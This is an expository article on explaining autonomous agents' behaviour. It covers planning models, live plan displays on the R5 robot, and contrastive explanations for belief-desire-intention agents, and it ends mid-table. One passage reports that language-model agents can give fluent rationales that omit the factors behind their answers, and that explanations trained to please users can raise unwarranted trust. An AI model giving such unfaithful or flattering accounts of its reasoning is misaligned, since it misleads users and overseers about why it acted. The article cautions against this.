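# Explaining what an autonomous agent does with a model of it: methods, and their effect on understanding and trust

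## What an explanation of an agent is for

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. An autonomous agent, such as a delivery robot or a software assistant that rearranges somebody's calendar, does this without a person approving each step. The people who use such an agent, supervise it or share a building with it often need to know how it chooses, but few of them could follow its program even if they had it. An explanation gives them either a simpler, readable model of how the agent picks its actions or an answer worked out from such a model.

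In the early 1980s, the developers of expert systems such as MYCIN (programs that encoded a specialist's reasoning) were already trying to explain complex processes clearly, according to Rosenfeld and Richardson's *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019). The first explanations of agents listed the program's logic step by step, and readers needed the designer's technical knowledge to follow them. Rosenfeld and Richardson think such listings suit debugging better than other uses.

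### Planning agents and the courier robot

A planning agent chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal, using some model of what its actions do. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, write such a model as five things: a set of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions, an initial state, a goal, and a cost for each action. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can do it, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. The agent can do an action in state *s* only if *s* contains all the action's preconditions. The next state is then

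(*s* \ *dels*) ∪ *adds*

which means: take *s*, strike out the facts that the action makes false (*dels*), and put in the facts that it makes true (*adds*). A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if carrying it out from the initial state leads to a state where the goal holds, its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is optimal if no valid plan is cheaper.

Take a courier robot, an invented example, whose goal is to deliver a parcel from the dock to the office. It has five actions.

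| Action | Cost | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| load | 1 | robot at dock, parcel at dock | parcel on robot, no longer at dock |
| seal | 1 | sealing kit present | parcel lift-safe |
| take-lift | 2 | robot at dock, parcel lift-safe | robot at office, no longer at dock |
| take-ramp | 5 | robot at dock | robot at office, no longer at dock |
| hand-over | 1 | robot at office, parcel on robot | parcel delivered, no longer on robot |

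A dry parcel is lift-safe from the start, but a liquid one must be sealed first, and there is no sealing kit at the dock. So when a liquid parcel arrives, the robot can do neither seal nor take-lift, and its lowest-cost plan is load, take-ramp, hand-over (1 + 5 + 1 = 7).

A user may know only the names of the actions and their costs. From the names she can guess obvious conditions, such as that the robot must load a parcel before handing it over, but not that take-lift requires a lift-safe parcel. She expects the robot to perform load, take-lift and hand-over at a total cost of 4, but sees it carry out a plan that costs 7. Her mental model of the robot, meaning her beliefs about how it works and what it will do, lacks the precondition that rules out the lift. Sreedharan and colleagues attribute the need for explanation to this kind of gap. They stress that surprising behaviour need not be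 a mistake, since we would also be surprised if a toddler made an optimal chess move. The robot's detour is optimal given what the robot can do, but it looks wasteful to the user.

Some agents follow a policy instead of planning. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. Someone may have written the rule ("parcel on board and not lift-safe: take the ramp"), or the agent may have learned it through training. A learned rule can be stored in the weights of a neural network, where no single line corresponds to the lift-safe condition. Someone watching from the corridor might not be able to tell the two kinds of courier apart.

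The table above is a symbolic model, a description of an agent in named facts, actions, goals and rules that a person can read. It can describe a planning agent or a policy. The alternative is to point at things, which soon becomes unwieldy for a sequence of decisions because the explainer has to replay stretches of the journey and indicate what mattered in each. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that people prefer symbols because they are compact and take less effort to process. Symbols require a shared vocabulary, though, so a user who has no idea what would make a parcel safe for a lift would learn nothing from the term "lift-safe".

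### Why watching is often not enough

Suppose a receptionist has watched the courier robot for a month in which every parcel was dry. The trace, the record of the robot's situations and actions, shows it taking the lift on every trip. Because the trace includes no liquids, the receptionist will wrongly predict that the robot will take the lift with its first liquid parcel.

An observer who sees the detour learns little about why the robot avoided the lift. The lift may be closed to liquids, to heavy parcels, or at night. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a model with *k* doubtful components stands for 2^*k* possible models, so these three doubtful preconditions give eight. If the parcel was liquid and heavy and travelled at night, and if the robot always takes the most efficient route open to it, the trip rules out only the model in which take-lift has none of the three preconditions.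 The other seven do not all give the same prediction about what the robot will do with a heavy, dry parcel tomorrow morning.

The reason for an action can also lie much later in the plan. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to keep supply within thermal limits at the evening peak. The planner acted early because demand at the peak would be too high for anyone to reconfigure the network, but an engineer watching that afternoon would have seen no reason for the change.

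Goals are hidden as well. A robot halfway up the ramp may be on its way to the office or to a charging point beyond it. Research on plan and goal recognition tries to infer goals from observed behaviour. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, which runs an existing planner on each candidate goal and uses the results to evaluate the candidates. This gives the observer a ranking of possible goals, and the behaviour may not support a firmer conclusion.

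### Four things a person may want

A person may want to know what the agent will do. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews what philosophy and psychology have learned about explanation. It credits the psychologist Fritz Heider with the view that people seek explanations to build a stable model of someone or something, which they can then use for prediction and control. Prediction requires knowledge that applies to new situations. Researchers distinguish global explanations, which describe how a system decides in general, from local explanations, which describe a single decision.

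Asking why the agent did something is a narrower request. A user who has just seen the robot turn towards the ramp wants a reason for that turn. "Because it brought me closer to the goal" is not enough, since that is true of nearly every action in a sensible plan. Fox and colleagues treat a request for explanation as an attempt to get knowledge that the questioner lacks and believes the system has. In the courier's case, that knowledge is that a precondition of take-lift was unmet.

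An explanation can also tell people what the agent can do. Fox and colleagues expect people to ask a planner "why can't you do that?", and they give two reasons an action may be out of reach. The current state may not satisfy the action's preconditions, which existing plan-checking software can report. Or the action may be possible but lead to a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. This second reason is much harder to explain, because a proof that no plan exists may rest on an exhaustive search, and nobody has a good way to turn such a search into a short argument. The courier's trouble with the lift is of the first kind. An office manager who learns the preconditions also learns that the robot could use the lift for liquids if somebody bought it a sealing kit. Watching the robot at a dock without kits would not have shown this.

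Finally, a person may have to decide whether to rely on the agent. The goal here is appropriate trust, which means relying on the agent where it is reliable and not elsewhere. Mirsky and colleagues say that designers should aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance, and should measure success by whether people delegate, check and intervene when they should, not by their approval alone.

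The distinction matters because an explanation can raise trust that isn't warranted. Miller notes that an explainer who wants to win trust may do better with a less likely but more convincing explanation than with the true cause. He separates explanation from justification, which is an argument that a decision was good and need not reflect how the system reached it. For similar reasons, Sreedharan and colleagues warn against training a system to produce whatever explanations leave its users happy.

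Success at one of these purposes does not guarantee success at another. A porter who has noticed that the robot takes liquids by the ramp can predict its route without knowing the reason for it, but his rule will fail once a sealing kit is available. A user who hears "the parcel is not lift-safe" has a correct reason for one detour but still cannot say what the robot would do if the ramp were closed. Either of them might trust the robot too much or too little. An experiment that measures success at only one of the four purposes therefore provides little evidence about the other three.

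### What people ask for

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other, and two of his major findings are especially useful here. First, people ask contrastive questions: they want to know why one thing happened instead of another they had in mind, which philosophers call the foil. Second, they want a few relevant causes, rarely the complete set. In one example he gives, a psychologist charted the causes in a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident and found over 20 events and 30 causes, of which people pick out only a handful. The foil largely determines which causes are relevant. If the user expected the courier robot to take the lift, the relevant cause of its detour is that the parcel is not lift-safe. If she expected it to wait at the dock until a kit arrived, that answer doesn't help her, because the parcel would be unsafe for the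 lift even if the robot had waited. A charged battery and a clear ramp were also causes of the trip, but she is unlikely to want to hear about them.

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people videos of plans from three domains and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why", 6 with "what" and 5 with "how". The researchers classed 151 (89.9%) as contrastive and local.

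That percentage depends somewhat on how the questions are sorted. The largest category, with 75 questions, is "why is action A used in the plan, rather than not being used?", where the foil is only the absence of the action. Miller reports the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that "why P rather than not-P?" amounts to a request for all the causes of P. If so, such a foil gives the explainer little help. In 35 questions, people contrasted one named action with another in the same state. The people in the study also knew the planning model well, and newcomers may ask different questions. Krarup and colleagues recount that when engineers introduced automated planning for drilling, users at first asked mostly global questions, to check the model and build trust in it, and moved on to local questions about particular actions once they understood it.

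Van Bouwel and Weber, whose work Miller discusses, deny that every why-question has an implicit foil. They hold that people also ask questions without a foil, out of curiosity, and that the answer to these is an unbroken causal account.

The preference for few causes has limits too. In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) gave 286 people short scenarios containing either one relevant detail or three, and asked how complex a satisfying explanation would have to be. The average answer on a nine-point scale was 4.95 for scenarios with one detail and 5.59 for those with three, a modest difference that goes against any fixed rule that shorter is better. *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* reports that people preferred a set of causes jointly sufficient for the effect to the single factor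 that differed between the two cases. Nobody has run the experiment with the courier, but "the parcel is liquid and there is no sealing kit" may well satisfy people more than "the parcel is liquid".

### Where the model comes from

An explainer can get a readable model of an agent from two sources. A design-derived explanation comes from the agent's own program, plan, goals or design description. The courier's maker, for example, can read the precondition for take-lift in the file that defines it. A learned model is one that other people build from the agent's answers or recorded behaviour, without reading its program. It is the only option for a black-box agent, whose program and internal state the explainer cannot inspect. An outsider might give the courier a dry parcel, then a liquid one, then a liquid one with a sealing kit beside it, and work out the same precondition from the three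 routes.

Planning agents suit design-derived explanation because their developers keep the model of what the agent can do separate from the general-purpose software that searches for a plan. Fox and colleagues cite a maxim for this separation, that a planning model should contain "axioms, not advice." A user can therefore understand the courier's table without knowing anything about search algorithms. Because of the separation, however, explanations that work through the model cannot directly address questions about the planning process itself, a limit Krarup and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

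The fidelity of an explanation or model, which is how closely it matches what the agent does and why, matters more than whether it was derived from the agent's design or learned. Rosenfeld and Richardson, who call this faithfulness, reserve the word "transparent" for explanations that a user can readily understand and whose logic is the agent's own, which excludes anything that comes from a separate explanatory tool. Designers often build such tools themselves, so even an explanation from the manufacturer can simplify. Miller thinks an agent should have a second, more abstract symbolic model of its own decision-making that is used only for explaining, even where the original is already readable, and he accepts that this model may be only an approximation.

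Agents built on language models complicate the division because they generate explanations of their own behavior when asked. Mirsky and colleagues caution that a fluent rationale can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even if it doesn't identify the recommendation's real basis, and that the reasoning steps such a model writes out can omit factors that influenced its answer. Such an account comes from the agent but isn't computed from the agent's design. It is better to treat it as another of the agent's answers, from which outsiders might learn a model of the agent, and to check it against what the agent does.

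## Showing people the agent's plan while it runs

The most direct way to give people a model of an agent is to show its plan on a screen and highlight the part it is carrying out. Nobody has to build a separate explanation. The display is design-derived because it combines the plan the agent runs on with the agent's reports of which part is active. A screen for the courier robot would show load, take-ramp and hand-over in a row, with take-ramp highlighted while the robot climbs.

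In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested such a display on R5, a low-cost tracked robot that roams a space looking for people, as a rescue robot might after a building collapse. They were interested in unplanned encounters, where someone with no training comes across a robot unexpectedly.

### A plan made of priorities

Unlike the courier, which works out a sequence of actions in advance, R5 follows a reactive plan, a stored set of priorities and conditions that the robot keeps checking against its sensors. The top level of the plan consists of drives, which are roughly the robot's possible goals. Each drive has a priority and a releaser, the condition that switches it on. An active drive starts a small plan of its own, which a higher-priority drive can interrupt. R5 has six drives, listed here from highest to lowest priority.

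| Drive | Releaser | What R5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | close to an obstacle, and not busy confirming a human | shuts down for a fixed interval to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | motor current reaches a threshold | stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | moving while its head is not scanning | scans ahead for obstacles |
| Detect Human | has travelled a set distance since it last confirmed a human, is near an obstacle, and senses heat | moves and shows coloured lights, to get a person to move about in front of it |
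| Emergency Avoid | corner sensors pick up a nearby obstacle | reverses a little and turns to the clearer side |
| Roam | not sleeping | drives around, slowing and turning for obstacles |

Sleep is an odd case, since its priority starts very low and climbs steadily until the robot has slept.

Suppose R5 is roaming and gets too close to a wall. Emergency Avoid interrupts Roam, and the robot backs away. If it jams while reversing, the motor current rises, Protect Motors takes over from Emergency Avoid, and R5 stops and signals for help. An onlooker sees the robot back away and stop, and has to guess whether it has broken down, finished its job or noticed something.

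### From the planner to the screen

Instinct, the software that runs R5's reactive plan, reports on every element of the plan while the plan runs. It uses six callbacks, which are functions the planner calls when something happens. Five report an element's status (executing, succeeded, failed, error or in progress), and the sixth reports sensor activity. R5 sends these reports as text over WiFi to a server, which logs them. Each report includes the time in milliseconds since the run started.

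The reports go to ABOD3, a plan editor that draws the plan as a tree and can read either the live feed or a saved log. In *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) explain that an element flashes when the planner calls it, glows according to how many recent calls it has had, and then dims over an interval the user can set. A planner of this kind may make thousands of calls a minute, so the fading glow gives viewers a trail they can follow. ABOD3 can also use the time stamps to play a recorded run in step with a video of the robot.

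Such a display accurately shows which drive the planner is running, but the labels are less reliable. R5 starts Detect Human when it senses heat, and Wortham and his co-authors concede that an animal could trigger it and that the method is not very accurate. A viewer who takes the label literally will think R5 can recognise people.

### Two experiments with R5

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 in a pen with various objects and a researcher. The researchers split them into two groups matched on traits such as age, gender and programming experience. One group saw only the robot. The other also saw the ABOD3 display, collapsed to show little more than the six drives, with no explanation of what it meant. Afterwards, participants described in their own words what the robot's task was, why it stopped every so often, why its lights flashed and what the person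 in the video was doing. A researcher who did not know which group an answer came from gave it 0, 1 or 2 points for accuracy. The team dropped the question about stopping because it turned out to be ambiguous, so the maximum score was 6.

The second experiment took place at a science centre in Bristol. Over three days, 55 adult visitors each watched the robot R5 for at least three minutes. A large monitor beside the pen was on for some periods and off for others.

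| | Video, robot only | Video, with display | Science centre, robot only | Science centre, with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of description (mean score) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rated intelligence, 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The gain in accuracy was significant both for the video (p=0.0065) and at the science centre (p=0.0013). The score nearly doubled, and the results were almost the same in both settings.

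The scores are rough. Only one person marked the answers, so we can't tell how far a second marker would have agreed. The marker wasn't told which group each answer came from, but an answer that echoed the wording of a drive could have revealed it. The researchers deliberately used a coarse scale because they were looking for a big difference in general understanding. At the science centre they reworded the question about stopping and counted it again, which should have raised the maximum from 6 to 8, but the paper still gives the range as 0 to 6. It is safer to compare the two groups within each experiment than to treat 3.52 as a proportion of the maximum score.

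At the science centre, a visitor's group also depended on when they came. Those who saw the display were on average eight years younger (40 against 48), and nine of the 27 had a science or engineering degree, against five of the 28 who did not see it. These imbalances could explain some of the difference in results there, but not the result of the video study, where the groups were better matched.

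A bigger problem is that the labels on the display gave away much of the answers. Somebody who reads "Detect Human" on a screen can mostly answer "what is the robot's task?" and partly explain why the lights flash. This is real understanding, and it is what a passer-by would need. But no group saw a plain printed list of the drives, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the live highlighting from the effect of reading six labels.

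Viewers may not always have connected the display with what the robot was doing. ABOD3 lit up the Sleep drive whenever R5 stood still with its lights off, but only one person in the video group with the display worked out that the robot was sleeping. At the science centre, where the question mentioned the lights going out, six people got it right. Many of those who saw the display still had a poor model of the robot, even some with science or engineering degrees. One of these graduates wondered whether R5 was mapping the area before throwing something into a bucket, and another thought it was looking for certain colours.

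The experiments show that people gave better accounts of what the robot R5 was doing and why, but no question tested whether they could predict what it would do next.

In the video study, 65% of people who saw the display said that the robot was thinking, against 36% of those who did not. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to use fewer human terms for the robot when they could see how it worked. They guess that people assume getting around a room is easy and are struck by how many steps it takes. I would not rely much on this result, because the p-value was 0.050, the questionnaire covered several other outcomes, and the difference at the science centre was small and not significant (p=0.500). Ratings of intelligence hardly changed in either study.

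### What the live highlighting adds

Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2021), in *Improving HRI through Robot Architecture Transparency*, came closer to isolating the effect of the highlighting. They gave 81 people half an hour to teach a simulated robot the names of three regions in an apartment. All of them watched a video of more than eight minutes on how the robot chooses its behaviours and had a diagram of those behaviours on screen. For some, the diagram was live, showing the current sensor values, colouring each precondition green if it was met and red if it wasn't, and zooming in on the behaviour the robot was executing. Some participants also did a tutorial in which they programmed the behaviours themselves.

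The live diagram did not significantly change scores on a multiple-choice test about how the robot worked, but the programming tutorial raised them (p=0.0060). The test was hard. People with neither aid averaged 39%, and guessing would give about 33% because each question offered three statements.

More people reached the goal with the live diagram alone (17 of 21, or 81%) than with neither aid (13 of 20, or 65%). Hindemith et al. interpret this as a sign that people with the diagram had learned something the test missed. They may be right, but the groups were small, and they report no significance test for the difference.

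The live display helped R5's viewers more than it helped people in this study, which suggests that much of the benefit may come from the labels. R5's viewers could learn the names of the drives only from the display, whereas everyone in this study had already been given the names and a lesson. The two tests also differed in other ways, since people described a robot's behaviour in one and answered questions about the structure of its software in the other.

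### Speech and augmented reality

A robot in a corridor may have no monitor beside it to display its plan. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) instead had a robot speak its choices of behaviour aloud. In their initial experiments, the speech significantly improved people's understanding of the robot, by an amount comparable to the gain from the visual display, but had no significant effect on their emotional response. Speech cannot report thousands of calls a minute, so the designer has to choose a small part of the plan to voice.

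Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham (2019), in *Robots That Make Sense*, moved the display to a phone. Their app, ABOD3-AR, uses augmented reality, drawing graphics over the live picture from the phone's camera. The user marks the robot on the screen. The app then tracks the robot and shows its drives next to it, with their priority numbers. Tapping a drive opens the part of the plan beneath it.

The researchers tried the app with 45 people in a public space at the University of Bath. They expected it to make people's mental models more accurate, but the results they tabulate are impressions of the robot on five-point scales, which don't show whether people understood it. One group rated R5 as more alive than the other did (3.27 against 2.39), more lively (4.14 against 3.30) and friendlier (3.77 against 3.17). Rotsidis and his co-authors credit the app with these higher ratings, but their method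 section describes the group with the lower ratings as the one that used the app. If that description is correct, the effect was the opposite.

### Showing the plan before the robot moves

Some systems show the plan earlier, while the user can still change it. *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) presents Polaris, in which the user states goals such as "lunch delivered" and a planner fills in the actions. Its Plan Visualizer screen lists those actions over a map, and the user can click on one to see the state of the world that would follow it.

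Porfirio and his co-authors asked 32 people to program a robot to help tidy up after a dinner, 17 with the Plan Visualizer and 15 without it. Plans made with the visualizer needed less human effort to complete the task (p=0.017), but the other two measures of plan quality showed no significant difference. The visualizer had only a marginal effect on whether the robot then behaved as people had expected (p=0.082).

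Four of the 17 participants never opened the Plan Visualizer or opened it and did nothing with it, and their plans could achieve an average of 0.75 objectives out of the task's four. The eight who used it to check and correct their work averaged 3.625. The visualizer may not explain this difference, because people who already knew robots also made better plans and may have been readier to use it.

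*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lets users edit the plan. A person types a task for a pair of robot arms, and a language model turns it into a list of steps such as "pick and place". Each step opens into smaller ones, such as moving to a position or closing the gripper. The user can run the plan in a physics simulation, go through it step by step, change it, and then send it to the real arms.

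Each of the 35 participants used three versions of the system on a kitchen task such as clearing a table. One version hid the plan, one showed only its main steps, and the full version let people open, step through and edit everything. On a seven-point scale of transparency, the full version scored 4.77 and the version that hid the plan scored 4.34 (p=0.026). People also felt more in control with the full version than with the hidden plan. The main-steps version did not differ significantly from either of the others on transparency or control.

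Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need both to see the plan and to interact with it. Their results fit that view but don't establish it, because the full version was not significantly better than the one that showed only the main steps. The full version also added three things at once (finer detail, stepping through and editing), and any of them could have produced the gain.

For the transparency score, SHRIMP participants rated statements such as "It is clear to me what the robot does", and nobody checked whether they were right. In the R5 experiments, researchers marked people's descriptions against the robot's actual drives. The two kinds of measure can give different results. In the R5 video study, the display nearly doubled accuracy but barely changed the share of people who said they understood the robot's objective. The SHRIMP result is therefore evidence that people feel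 better informed when they can work on a plan, but finding out whether they are would require a test of their knowledge. The SHRIMP participants' success at the kitchen tasks did not differ significantly between the versions.

### What a designer has to decide

How much of the plan to show depends partly on the task. In the SHRIMP study, the full version took more effort to use than the one with only the main steps, but the difference was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest of the three tasks. One participant found the extra controls unnecessary for that task because the robot already had the positions right. Deciding how much to show is harder with many robots, and Theodorou and colleagues suggest showing a swarm as a single entity, with averages instead of details for each robot.

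What to show also depends on the audience. Theodorou and his co-authors cite a field study in which people without a technical background neither understood nor remembered information from sensors, which developers need to find faults. For the courier, the receptionist might see three or four named steps, while the maintenance engineer might see the whole tree with its sensor readings. The Polaris study warns that some people will not open a display they have to ask for, and recommends showing users feedback as soon as they change something.

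A designer could instead have the robot alert people only when it detects that its behaviour is abnormal. This spares them a constant stream of information, but the robot may fail to detect its own mistakes. A permanent display also has drawbacks. A screen on the courier that names each parcel's destination lets everyone in the corridor see who is getting what, and a companion robot may be less useful to its owner when its workings are visible.

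A display of the running plan does not show why the robot left out other actions. The courier's screen highlights take-ramp, but a user who expected the robot to use the lift wants to know why it did not choose take-lift. A display could also list the actions that the robot did not choose and mark their unmet preconditions in red, as the live diagram in the apartment study did for behaviours. With more than a few actions, the user would have to search that list for the one she had in mind, whereas a system that answers why-questions can start from that action.

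Showing the plan also leaves out the reasons behind it. R5 sleeps only near obstacles because its designers did not want anyone to trip over it in the middle of a room. The plan contains the condition but not that reason, so highlighting the plan cannot reveal it. A courier that had learned its policy as neural network weights would have no named drives or actions to highlight unless somebody first built a readable model of it.

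## Answering "why did you do that?" from the agent's goals and beliefs

To explain why an agent did one thing instead of another, a system needs to know what other options the agent had and what decided between them. The programs of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents contain much of this information. A BDI agent's beliefs are the facts it has stored about itself and its surroundings, some of which may be wrong. Its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing, usually together with the plans it has picked for them. According to *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, by Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, such an agent typically updates its beliefs from its sensors, finds the plans that fit what has happened, picks one, carries out a step of it, and then starts again.

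The courier robot works out a new sequence of actions for each parcel, whereas a BDI agent picks from a library of plans that a programmer wrote in advance. Each plan has three parts: a trigger, a condition that must hold before the agent can use the plan, and a body of actions and smaller goals.

According to the psychologist Bertram Malle, people explain a deliberate action by giving three kinds of reasons: desires, beliefs and what he calls valuings, which are positive or negative attitudes towards an action or its outcome. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues based the explanation method in *Why Bad Coffee?* on these three because they expected people to find familiar concepts easy to follow. The usual BDI design has no valuings, so they added preferences between options. In such an agent, beliefs are just stored facts and preferences are just rankings.

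### The goal-plan tree

A goal-plan tree shows how an agent's goals break down into smaller goals and finally into actions. The leaves are actions, each with its preconditions and effects. Every other node is a goal, and its type determines what the agent does with the nodes directly below it (its children). *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses five goal types.

| Type | What the agent does with the children |
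|---|---|
| all | does all of them, in any order |
| seq | does all of them, in a fixed order |
| one | chooses one whose condition holds |
| sone | goes through them in a fixed order and takes the first whose condition holds |
| xone | takes the only one available, because their conditions exclude one another |

The standard example in this research is an agent that wants coffee. Its top goal is a choice (type "one") between three sequences:

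- Kitchen coffee is free but bad, and this option requires that a staff card is available. The agent gets a card, goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee. Getting the card is a further choice, between the agent's own card and a colleague's.
- Office coffee is free and decent, but Ann must be in her office. The agent goes there, takes a coffee pod and makes the coffee.
- Shop coffee is good but costs money, which the agent must have. It goes to the shop, pays and gets the coffee.

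### Computing the full answer

To answer "why did you do X?", the method finds the action X in the tree and works upwards to the top goal, collecting desires, beliefs and valuings on the way.

The desires are the goals above X. The method leaves out any goal that is a choice between options, because the option the agent took is more informative. Someone who hears that the agent wanted kitchen coffee doesn't also need to hear that it wanted coffee.

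The beliefs come from three places:

- The method collects the preconditions of X and of every action the agent did before X. It skips any precondition that an earlier step in the sequence was bound to bring about. Being at the shop is a precondition of getting coffee there, for example, but going to the shop already takes care of it.
- It adds the conditions on X itself and on the goals above it.
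- At each choice on the way up, it adds the failed conditions of the options that were not available. If the choice has a fixed order (sone), only the options ahead of the chosen one count. If the conditions exclude one another (xone), it adds none of them, because the condition of the chosen option already implies that the others failed.

The method derives valuings from the available options that the agent passed over. When the agent makes an ordinary choice of one option, the method records that the agent preferred that option to every other one available.

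In the published example, the agent gets its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. The agent has money, a colleague could have lent it a card, and Ann is out. The method returns six factors in answer to "why did you get your own card?" The last column of the table shows which of these remain when the question is "why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?"

| Factor | Kind | Where it comes from | With the foil |
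|---|---|---|---|
| wanted kitchen coffee | desire | goal above the action | removed |
| had its own card | belief | precondition of the action | kept |
| a staff card was available | belief | condition on kitchen coffee | removed |
| Ann was not in her office | belief | failed condition on office coffee | removed |
| preferred its own card to a colleague's | valuing | choice of card | kept |
| preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | valuing | choice of coffee | removed |

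The method infers from the agent's choice that it preferred kitchen coffee, so the listener learns little more from the valuings in this list than that the agent could have gone to the shop and didn't. Winikoff and colleagues make valuings more informative by labelling each option with its coffee quality, cost and distance. Their software can then produce an English sentence explaining that the agent accepted worse coffee, although quality mattered most to it, because the kitchen was cheaper and closer.

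A preference inferred from a choice can also mislead. Gwendolen, the BDI language that Koeman and colleagues used, by default picks the first usable plan listed in the program. If a programmer modelled such an agent's options as an ordinary choice, the answer would present the order of the plans as a preference. The ordered type, sone, avoids this because the method derives no valuings from it.

The earlier version of the method has two more kinds of factor. One, called a link, is a later step that the action makes possible, as when the agent goes to the kitchen in order to get coffee there. The other is a failed attempt, such as when the agent sets off for Ann's office, finds that she has left for a meeting and goes to the shop instead.

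### Adding "instead of F"

People mostly ask contrastive questions, as Miller's survey and the questions that Krarup and colleagues collected both suggest. Winikoff treats the foil F as a filter on the full answer. Three rules do most of the work:

- Goals that lie above both X and F drop out, along with their conditions, because they can't explain why the agent did one and not the other.
- Choices count only from the point where the paths to X and F separate, downwards. Anything the agent decided higher up would have been the same for F.
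- The preconditions of earlier actions drop out. Here Winikoff relies on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation: a person who asks about X implies that X was the first thing they had not expected, so they already accept what came before.

In the coffee example, both cards are options within the kitchen plan, so the first rule removes the desire for kitchen coffee and the belief that a staff card was available. The second rule removes Ann's absence and the preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee, because both belong to the higher-level choice of where to get coffee. The remaining explanation is that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

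The rule about earlier actions had nothing to remove there because getting the card came first. The courier shows it at work. Suppose its maker had written it as a BDI agent, with a top goal that is a fixed sequence: load, reach the office, hand-over. Reaching the office is a choice between take-lift (if the parcel is lift-safe), seal followed by take-lift (if there is a sealing kit) and take-ramp (no condition). A liquid parcel arrives, there is no kit, and the robot takes the ramp. The full answer has five factors:

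- the robot wanted to deliver the parcel
- the robot was at the dock
- the parcel was at the dock
- the parcel was not lift-safe
- there was no sealing kit

If the user asks "why the ramp instead of the lift?", the method leaves out the delivery goal because it lies above both routes. It also leaves out the parcel's position, which was a precondition of loading it. Three factors remain, and the user needs two of them. The third, that the robot was at the dock, doesn't explain the choice, because take-lift requires it too. It remains because the method keeps every precondition of the chosen action X without checking whether the alternative F shares it.

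How much the filter removes depends on where the two paths separate. If someone asks the coffee agent why it got its own card instead of going to the shop, the paths separate at the top of the tree. Applying Winikoff's definitions to this foil gives all six factors, including Ann's absence and the preference between the two cards, even though neither relates to the shop.

### When nobody names the foil

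Often a person just asks "why did you do X?" and leaves the foil for the listener to guess. Winikoff handles this by computing the answer for every valid foil and combining the results:

answer(X) = the union of answer(X instead of F), over all valid foils F

A factor is therefore left out only if it is irrelevant for every foil the person might have had in mind. A valid foil F is an action the agent did not do but could have done in place of X. Checking this exactly would mean searching through possible runs of the agent, so Winikoff uses a simpler test. X and F must lie under different options of the same choice, and each must be a possible first action of its option.

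The valid foils for getting one's own card are getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. Going to the shop brings back all six factors by itself, so the union over all three foils does too. In this example, the contrastive method therefore doesn't help a person who doesn't name the foil.

### How much shorter the answers are

A contrastive answer cannot be longer than the full one, because the filter only removes factors. To find out how much shorter it is, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees and compared the two answers for every action in each tree and every valid foil. The trees had at least 20 nodes, a maximum depth of five, and two to five children under each goal. He based these settings on an existing tree for a pancake-making agent.

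Once the full answer had more than about 10 factors, the median length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly constant as the full answer got longer. Contrastive answers were also much shorter than full ones for two trees from a competition for BDI systems, one for controlling an elevator and one for logistics.

This is good evidence that contrastive answers stay manageable as agents become more complex, provided the person names the foil. But the test gave every valid foil equal weight, and real users will ask about some far more than others. If they mostly ask about foils that separate from the action near the top of the tree, as the shop does, contrastive answers will leave out fewer factors. The test also didn't measure whether the remaining factors were the ones people wanted.

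### Which reasons people prefer

Several studies have asked people to rate or rank explanations that differ in content. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* (2010), Broekens, Harbers and colleagues showed 30 people explanations of 11 actions of an agent that makes pancakes. Ten people saw each action explained by the goal directly above it in the tree, ten by the belief that made it possible, and ten by the next goal or action. All 30 rated how useful and natural each explanation they saw was.

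Explanations that gave the goal above the action did slightly better on average, but the best kind of explanation varied by action, and three actions did better with the next goal. Participants also chose their own explanations from the elements of the tree, and Broekens and colleagues concluded from these choices that every action seemed to need at least one element besides its goal. The study had ten people per group, too few to support fine distinctions, but the later studies also found that a single reason is usually not enough.

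Winikoff and colleagues gave the coffee scenario to 109 people online, who each saw the agent get coffee in one of three ways and ranked five explanations of it. The two that did best were a combination of valuings and beliefs, and a concrete valuing that compared the coffee with the alternatives, such as better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. Both beat beliefs alone and also beat a goal together with the belief that enabled the action. An abstract valuing, simply that this was the best coffee available, came last in two of the three groups but was a good explanation in the group whose agent had gone to the shop.

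In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) asked participants, many of them students, to imagine that they usually walked or cycled home, and that a phone assistant called SAM had just bought them a bus ticket without asking. The participants then ranked five explanations for the purchase.

| Explanation | Contents | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
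| E1 | valuings, beliefs, desires and links | middle |
| E2 | valuings and beliefs | top |
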